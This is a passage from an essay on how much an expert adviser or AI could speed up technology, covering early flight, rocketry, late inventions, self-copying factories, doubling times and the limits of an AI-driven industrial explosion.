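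The Wright brothers learned things from practice that they had not thought to calculate. When they twisted the wings to lift one side in free flight, the wing at the steeper angle slowed and dropped instead. They fixed this with a movable rudder. An adviser could have predicted the drop from the extra drag on that wing, but the brothers would still have had to learn to fly, which they practiced in nearly 1,000 glides in September and October 1902.

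The Wright brothers flew with an engine in December 1903. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports a finding from the writer Brian Potter's review of inventions that engines became light enough for their power around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for powered flight. An adviser might therefore have saved about 15 years. Gliders need no engine, so with the right drawings, carpenters and weavers could probably have built one centuries before Lilienthal.

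### From Tsiolkovsky's equation to Sputnik

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a study of how rockets could reach space. His equation for the speed a rocket gains follows from Newton's laws. When a rocket of mass m throws a little mass dm backwards at speed u, its own speed rises by u × dm/m. Adding up these gains as the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives u × ln(m₀/m₁). William Moore, who taught mathematics at a British military academy, had published similar calculations for gunpowder rockets by 1813, but nobody used them to plan a trip into space.

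Circling just above the Earth takes 7.9 kilometres a second. Air resistance and the climb against gravity raise the speed that a rocket's engines must supply to about 9.4. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, the ratio of full to empty mass is

m₀/m₁ = e^(9.4/3) ≈ 23.

A single-stage rocket that weighs 23 times as much full as empty is 1 − 1/23, or about 96 per cent, propellant, and the tanks, engines and cargo have to fit into the remaining 4 per cent. Gunpowder would not work as the propellant because its exhaust reaches only about 0.8 kilometres a second, so the rocket would have to weigh some 127,000 times as much full as empty.

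The same equation shows why builders stack rockets on top of one another. Embry-Riddle's *Worked Examples*, part of a university textbook, assumes in one example that the structure weighs 6 per cent as much as the structure and propellant together. A single stage built that way would reach only 8.4 kilometres a second, even with no cargo. If two stages supply 4.7 kilometres a second each, each needs a mass ratio of 4.8, which leaves about 16 per cent of its starting mass for whatever it carries. The cargo is then 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.5 per cent of the whole rocket. An adviser could have done these calculations for the villagers in a minute, and Tsiolkovsky had worked out much of this by the 1920s.

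Materials and pumps took longer. The propellant has to enter the engine at a higher pressure than the burning gas, say 30 atmospheres. A long aluminium tank that holds this pressure weighs at least 54 kilograms for each cubic metre of propellant. That much propellant weighs about a tonne, so the tank alone exceeds the 4 per cent limit. A tank of hammered copper, the villagers' only metal, would weigh about 270 kilograms for the same volume. Engineers therefore use thin, low-pressure tanks and a pump that raises the pressure just before the engine. The pump has to move many kilograms of propellant a second but weigh very little.

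Guidance also has to be accurate. If a satellite enters orbit 220 kilometres up at exactly the right speed but points one degree too high or too low, the lowest point of its orbit will be about 115 kilometres lower than planned, at 105 kilometres, where the air would soon bring it down. A person could not steer that precisely by eye, so rockets needed gyroscopes, accelerometers and machinery that could respond within a fraction of a second.

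In Massachusetts in 1926, Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres. The German army began funding larger rockets in 1932, and its V-2 flew successfully ten years later, on the third attempt. The V-2 had a turbine-driven pump, gyroscopes, and fuel that cooled the combustion chamber before burning. Forced labourers built most of the missiles, and thousands of them died. Soviet engineers started by copying the V-2 after the war and in 1954 received approval for the much larger R-7. Two of its first three flights failed in the summer of 1957, and on 4 October the R-7 launched Sputnik.

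For the first 29 of the 54 years, no government paid for a large liquid-fuelled rocket. When governments did pay, they wanted weapons. The Soviet Union built the R-7 to carry a hydrogen bomb weighing several tonnes, so it could easily lift an 84-kilogram satellite. The United States could perhaps have reached orbit first. In September 1956 its army launched a Jupiter-C rocket that might have reached orbit with a working final stage, but the government had given the satellite project to another team and the army flew a dummy stage.

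A lack of money explains only part of the 29 years. Strong aluminium alloys appeared only around 1909, and the aircraft industry spent the next decades learning to work with them. A government that started in 1903 would have had to develop both the alloys and the methods for working them itself. It would also have faced years of engine tests, as the builders of the F-1 did even in the 1960s. But an adviser in 1903 could have named good propellants, recommended stages and a cooled chamber, and assured officials that the project was possible. That assurance, if officials had believed it, might have saved the most time.

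The savings below are rough estimates, and they assume that people wanted the result.

| Step | Most useful theory | What else people needed | What an adviser could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and axle | Friction and the strength of wood | Metal chisels, draught animals, roads | Perhaps centuries on later improvements, little on the first wheel |
| Iron | How carbon monoxide removes oxygen | Charcoal, ore, trials with local materials | A thousand years or more |
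| Steel | The role of carbon and phosphorus | Hotter furnaces, strong bellows, heat-resistant linings | Centuries |
| Steam engine | Heat, and how bars bend | Accurate boring, money, coal mines to drain | Ten years after 1765, or up to fifty after 1712 |
| Cheap aluminium | Electromagnetism and electrochemistry | Copper wire, water power, a suitable solvent | At least fifty years |
| Powered flight | Lift, drag and control | A light engine, some wind-tunnel tests, practice | About 15 years, but centuries for gliders |
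| Orbit | The rocket equation and combustion | Alloys, pumps, guidance, full-scale tests, a government willing to pay | Perhaps one or two decades |

### Inventions that came late

If theory or a fresh idea could have shortened history a lot, many inventions should have been possible long before people made them. The economist Alex Tabarrok called these "ideas behind their time" in a 2010 Marginal Revolution post of the same name. One of his examples is experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have started in the eighteenth century but took off only in the 1960s.

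The hot-air balloon is a good physical example. The Montgolfier brothers flew theirs in 1783 with cloth, paper and a fire, and the principle goes back to Archimedes. Air at 100°C weighs about 0.26 kilograms less per cubic metre than at 20°C, so a balloon 12.4 metres across can lift roughly 260 kilograms. It needs about 480 square metres of cloth, which at 150 grams per square metre weighs 72 kilograms and leaves enough lift for a basket and two people. The villagers could fly this way long before they could make steel. But spinning and weaving that much cloth by hand would take one person many years, and the villagers might prefer to use it for clothes. Chinese craftsmen made small paper lanterns that flew on the same principle, but apparently nobody paid for a large one.

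The bicycle shows how hard it is to tell a missing idea from a missing material. Crawford (2019), the founder of The Roots of Progress, found that inventors spent centuries on heavy, human-powered four-wheeled carriages with ropes, gears or treadles. In 1817 Karl von Drais built a two-wheeler out of wood with iron tyres. It had no pedals, so the rider pushed off the ground with his feet, but Drais reached 12 miles an hour. Pedals became common only in the 1860s. The modern design, with a chain, arrived in 1885, and air-filled tyres in 1888.

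Crawford thought that a bicycle many people would buy had probably required good chains, gears and tyres, but that their absence did not explain why nobody had experimented with two wheels. He therefore looked for an explanation in wealth and culture. He later changed his mind. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?*, published by The Roots of Progress, he writes that an invention needs both the right materials and enough buyers, and that even then people need time to have the idea, find money and make it work. He is no longer surprised by how long the bicycle took, or by the half-century between Newcomen's engine and Watt's. A reader objected that this kind of explanation could account for any delay.

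The reader has a point, but the explanation matters less for an AI than for the history of invention. During part of the delay that Crawford now considers normal, people lacked the idea, and an adviser could have removed that part. Cartwrights had the wood and iron for Drais's machine for some two thousand years. An adviser could have described it to them and added Polanyi's rule for staying upright. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which sped up weaving, required only wood and string. Weavers had worked without it for about five thousand years, and when Kay introduced it, angry weavers drove him out of the country.

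Potter has looked for late inventions more systematically, using Claude to assess whether people could have made each invention on a long list earlier. For most, the answer was no. Marginal Revolution summarises the results as showing that people tend to invent useful things fairly soon after they become possible. The longest delays were for the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete. The delays were rather shorter for canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically.

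This is the broadest evidence available against large savings from ideas alone, but it may be off in either direction. Claude judged what was possible from written history, which often omits the small practical obstacles that defeated earlier attempts. But the list contains only things that people eventually invented, so it omits useful devices that they could have built in 1500 and still haven't thought of. Claude also took each period's science as given. People in 1700 couldn't have built a generator because they had never heard of induction, but they could have with an adviser.

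Mokyr's account of why techniques stalled suggests that such an adviser would have made the most difference in improving techniques that already existed. Inventing them often required no theory. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, points out that people flew before there was aeronautical engineering and made specialised metals before there was metallurgy. But Mokyr argues that people who did not know why a technique worked had no good way to improve it.

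Canning fits this pattern closely. Around 1800 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert learned to preserve food by sealing it in jars and boiling them, half a century before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause decay. Canners copied the method for decades, but some of their food still spoiled and they could not find out why. Scientists in Massachusetts worked out which bacteria survived boiling, and how much heat would kill them, only in the 1890s. The standard treatment for the most dangerous one is now about three minutes at 121°C. Each drop of 10 degrees multiplies the time needed by ten, so at 100°C it takes more than six hours. Cooks can reach 121°C in a sealed pot that holds twice the normal air pressure, and Denis Papin had built one in 1679.

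## How quickly tools, materials and supply chains can be built up

A foundry and a good smith could make Denis Papin's pressure cooker, but an electric toaster requires mines, refineries and chemical works in several countries, as the British designer Thomas Thwaites found when he tried to make one from raw materials.

### A toaster from rock

Thwaites bought the cheapest toaster he could find, for £3.49, and took it apart. In *How I built a toaster* (2010), he counts about 400 parts made of more than 100 materials. He had only nine months, so he settled for five materials: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

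A professor at the Royal School of Mines explained to Thwaites how to make steel and sent him to the library. Modern metallurgy textbooks were useless to him because he did not have a smelting plant. He had more luck with an old woodcut of a furnace, and built a copy with a leaf blower in place of the bellows. After a day and half a night he pulled out a lump that was not iron, and he had to finish the job in a microwave oven. He concluded that the smaller the scale you work on, the further back in time you have to go.

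When Thomas Thwaites was making his toaster, BP would not give him a jug of crude oil, and snails ate his potato-starch plastic, so he turned to plastic waste. According to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* (2009), the finished toaster cost £1,187.54, about 340 times as much as the original. He told Marketplace (2011) that he had no insulation for the wires and wore rubber shoes to switch the toaster on. The heating element glowed red for about five seconds and then melted.

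One likely reason is that he made the element from nickel. Manufacturers usually use a nickel-chromium alloy, which has about 15 times the electrical resistance of pure nickel at room temperature. At a fixed voltage, a wire gives off heat at a rate inversely proportional to its resistance, so a nickel wire of the same size would at first give off about 15 times as much heat.

With a text-trained model, Thwaites could have learned about the problem with the wire and found the woodcut in seconds, but he would still have had no refinery. He was also far from starting from nothing, since he had trains, a leaf blower, a microwave oven and mains electricity, while the villagers would have no electricity to run the toaster.

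### Moving into neighbouring products

Countries face a similar problem. In Harvard Magazine's *Hausmann and Hidalgo find wealthier economies are also more complex*, the economist Ricardo Hausmann explains that a country may lack the capabilities to make a complicated new product, and that those capabilities are hard to build up while the country makes nothing that uses them.

Hausmann and the physicist César Hidalgo used trade data to measure how close products are. If 40 countries are strong exporters of apples, 30 of pears and 24 of both, then 60 per cent of the apple exporters also export pears, and 80 per cent of the pear exporters also export apples. The closeness of the two products is the lower figure, 0.6. Over five years, a country had about a 15 per cent chance of becoming a strong exporter of a product whose closeness to one of its existing exports was 0.8. At a closeness of 0.1,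 the chance was almost zero.

These figures come from countries without AI advice, and they measure success in exporting a product, which is harder than making it regardless of cost. A text-trained model could help firms move into products less like the ones they already make if they are held back mainly by a lack of know-how, but it would help much less if they lack machines and suppliers.

In Thought Economics' *César Hidalgo on The Laws of Knowledge*, Hidalgo describes his favourite success story, the ironworks at Donetsk. John Hughes founded it on an empty plain in the Russian Empire. To make pig iron, one of the simplest industrial products, he brought seven ships of equipment and about 100 people. Ecuador later tried to start biotechnology, AI, robotics and aeronautics all at once in a new city called Yachay, and failed. Hidalgo thinks Yachay would have needed 300 ships. An AI could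 replace some of the people, but somebody would still have to build or ship the equipment.

### The last few per cent

*Closure* is the share of a productive system's parts and materials that it can make itself. The world economy has full closure because it has no outside suppliers. A village also has full closure if its people make all their axes and pots from local materials. A modern factory has very little closure but, unlike the villagers, it can buy what it lacks.

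Freitas and Zachary (1981) give a condition for reaching full closure. Let a factory contain n kinds of part, and let each kind require, on average, λ further kinds that the factory can't yet make. Those nλ kinds require nλ² more, and so on. If λ is less than 1, the total is

n + nλ + nλ² + … = n/(1 − λ).

If the list starts with 1,000 kinds of part, the total is 2,000 when λ is 0.5 and 100,000 when λ is 0.99. If λ is 1 or more, the list never ends.

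Early studies of manufacturing in space estimated that engineers could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The rest, sometimes called "vitamin parts", might include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Rare elements are also hard to supply. A lunar factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, while one designed around 18 elements would need only 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms of soil or less would supply more than 90 per cent of the material.

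RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing in 2005, can print about half of the parts needed to make a copy of itself, not counting screws. Its owner has to buy the motors, electronics and plastic, and assemble the copy by hand.

Microchips are probably the hardest to make of the "vitamin" parts, the ones a self-copying factory has to import. Silicon for chips can contain no more than about one foreign atom in a billion, or 50 trillion in each cubic centimetre. Chipmakers depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine steers it through a vacuum using mirrors smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. A rival that had every drawing of the machine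 would still need the equipment to polish and measure those mirrors.

The villagers could get to orbit without such chips, since the rocket that launched Sputnik had none. They would need bearings and accurate lathes, but accurate tools can be made from less accurate ones. British toolmakers of the nineteenth century made flat metal plates by scraping three of them until each fitted the other two. Two plates can fit together without being flat if one bulges and the other is hollow. But three plates with curvatures a, b and c all fit each other only when a = −b, b = −c and a = −c, which means that all three curvatures are zero. An AI could explain this method as soon as the villagers had iron plates, although the scraping is slow and takes skill.

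### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-tonne "seed" that would use only local materials. Robots would melt soil into paving slabs and dig up more for a chemical plant to separate into useful elements. Other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts under a roof of solar cells.

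According to Freitas and Zachary, who call their numbers crude, the seed factory would take a year to unpack and then make 100 tonnes of its own components every year. But the group chose one year as a trial value for the copying time and then estimated what equipment that would require, so the study is poor evidence that a factory can copy itself that fast.

They calculated that output could reach a million tonnes a year after ten years. This assumes that all the existing machines help to build each new factory, so it starts work sooner. If each factory copied only itself, there would be 512 after ten years, making about 51,000 tonnes a year.

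*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a smaller and cruder start. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people control from Earth. It builds a second generation from poor alloys, so those machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy. Later generations make better materials and 90, 95, 99 and finally 100 per cent of their own electronics.

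In Metzger and colleagues' slower scenario for building industry on the Moon, rockets deliver 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In their faster scenario, 41 tonnes from Earth grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. When they assumed the lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass rockets had to bring from Earth grew exponentially.

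The time each generation takes to build the next depends heavily on the speed of the printers. If the first eight each made half a kilogram of parts an hour and ran 70 per cent of the time, they would produce about 24.5 tonnes a year. A crude copy of the first set weighs about 19 tonnes, so it would take around nine months. Commercial printers managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour when Metzger and colleagues wrote. At that speed, each generation might need as long as ten years to build the next, though casting many identical parts in moulds would be faster.

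The model by Metzger and colleagues is a spreadsheet of mass, energy and production time. It treats a kilogram of chip-making machinery much like a kilogram of excavator. Metzger and colleagues chose the rising shares of locally made electronics as targets, and they expected robots to become skilled enough to build lithography machines as easily as people do.

This is still one of the closest published plans to a bare start with an expert adviser. Metzger and colleagues want the lunar industry to begin with something like the machines of the 1700s and go through the following centuries of technological progress in a few decades, because nobody would have to reinvent the technology. The villagers would have the same advantage in knowledge, but they would have no robots, printers or imported electronics, and most of them would be busy growing food.

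### Seventeen doublings

Suppose a project needs 10 million tonnes of machinery and starts with 100 tonnes. The machinery has to grow 100,000-fold, which takes about 17 doublings (2¹⁷ is 131,072). Starting with ten times as much machinery would save only about 3.3 doublings. The *doubling time*, the time a productive system takes to double its own capacity, therefore matters much more than the initial amount of machinery.

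In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Robin Hanson estimates that farming economies doubled about every thousand years and industrial ones double about every fifteen. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

| Doubling time | Example | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | Farming economies | 17,000 years |
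| 15 years | Today's world economy | 255 years |
| 1 year | NASA's lunar factory | 17 years |
| 3 months | A faster robot industry | A little over 4 years |
| 1 week | The fastest growth Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 4 months |

An AI with access to today's industry would start with far more than a 100-tonne seed. The world's steelworks make 10 million tonnes of steel in about two days, so the AI's difficulty would be converting existing materials and factories to new uses. For an AI starting with no industry, building the 100-tonne seed would itself be a huge achievement, because the seed has to contain every kind of machine needed to make the others.

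Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought describe three stages of faster growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots replace the workers, and with existing technology the number of robots and factories could double about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology could cut the doubling time to days or weeks.

Hadshar and Davidson expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. If, for example, the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, seventeen doublings would take 4.9 years, compared with 17 at a constant pace. Even an endless series would take five years. No real industry could keep this up, because the doubling time would eventually be shorter than the time needed to carry a part across the factory.

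In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate growth from the profits robots could earn. If a robot replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year, they assume it could bring its owner at least five times that, or $250,000. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in about five months, and the owner could buy another. Such profits would attract investors quickly, but the calculation doesn't measure how fast anyone can make robots. The profit per robot would also fall as robots became common and their owners competed.

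MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to living things that copy themselves quickly. Duckweed can double in less than two days, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* in less than ten minutes. Biologists measured the bacterium's speed in a rich broth that supplied many of the molecules it needs, the equivalent of vitamin parts. A factory starting from rock would have far more to make for itself.

### Copying an economy instead of a factory

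Nobody has finished designing a factory that can copy itself, but the existing economy already makes all its own machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast that economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work.

Binder uses tables in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. In a toy example, a machine can spend a year either smelting 10 tonnes of steel or turning 10 tonnes of steel into a new machine. An owner of 100 machines would have 50 smelt and 50 build, and would end the year with 150. At that rate, the number of machines doubles in about 1.7 years. Binder did a similar calculation for 402 industries, using their 2017 production methods, and found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time.

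Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Binder thinks an economy that reinvested only half its output could still double every 20 months.

Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, before growth speeds up, because today's economy makes few robots and far too few machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

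Binder's tables are better evidence than a design for a lunar factory because they describe industries that already work. But they are averages, so if only one firm makes a machine that every chip factory needs, a table that groups that firm with hundreds of others will not show the bottleneck.

He also assumes that robots can do everything an industrial worker does, which they can't yet. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents a model in which growth becomes at least ten times faster only if AI automates all of production or all of research. Otherwise, the tasks that still need people limit growth. Binder replies that people could move into those tasks. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. That works for packing boxes, but if the remaining task were polishing mirrors for lithography machines, the new workers would need years of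 training.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a much slower timetable. In its numerical example, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, AI automates cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The gap comes from the assumption that physical work takes far more computing power. However, Binder points out that the methods behind language models already help robots fold laundry and assemble boxes.

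### Robots and factories in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. It considers this trend unreliable because production started from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Manufacturers also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, with production doubling every ten months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling about every eight years.

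The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision gearboxes called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not limit production. The world makes about 3 million reducers of one important type a year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers don't require the clean rooms and nanometre accuracy of chipmaking, so Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase production 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand were high enough.

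With unlimited funding, a new robot factory could be ready in six to nine months in China, but most Western countries would need two years or more. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would require floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, and about 40,000 construction workers to build it.

A short calculation shows how such delays slow growth. Let each tonne of working machinery make a tonne of new machinery a year, and let the new machinery start work after a delay of τ years. If the stock grows in proportion to e^(gt), then

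g = e^(−gτ).

With no delay, g is 1 and the stock of machinery doubles in about eight months. A delay of nine months raises the doubling time to 13 months, and a delay of two years raises it to almost 20. Growing the stock 100,000-fold would take about 11.5 years with no delay, 18 years with the nine-month delay and 27 years with the two-year delay. An AI that found a way to open factories sooner could therefore save more time than one that slightly improved the robots.

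Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots do not yet build robots, so a very capable AI might do better. Wartime examples suggest that the buildup would still take years. In the Second World War, the United States had huge sums of money and an urgent need for synthetic rubber, and still took four years to build the industry from almost nothing.

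### Permits, ores and energy

Governments can slow growth by refusing permits. Binder replies that if one American state bans robot factories, the builders will move next door, and that countries will fear falling behind their rivals. This argument is convincing for factories, which can be built almost anywhere, but less so for mines, because copper has to be mined where the deposits are.

Binder doubts that ores would run short, because the world has enough minerals for a much larger economy and mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Even if mining became ten times as costly, the total cost of production would rise by only about 9 per cent. However, companies often need more than ten years to turn a discovery into a working mine, and spending more money can't supply the missing ore during that time. An AI could speed up the surveys and planning, but miners would still have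 to dig the shafts and build the roads.

The limit on energy is further away. Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and he estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. People now use about 20 terawatts, while the Earth's land and sea absorb roughly 80,000 terawatts of sunlight. After 12 doublings, industry would use as much energy as all that sunlight, but its waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable long before then unless industry moved into space.

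The villagers would run short of energy much sooner. With a simple furnace, they might burn 15 kilograms of charcoal for each kilogram of finished iron, and each kilogram of charcoal takes about six kilograms of wood. For 100 tonnes of iron, they would need 9,000 tonnes of wood, or a year's growth from more than 20 square kilometres of forest. An AI could show them how to build a more efficient furnace and, if there was coal nearby, how to bake it into coke. Until they had done that, the forest's growth would limit how much iron they could make.
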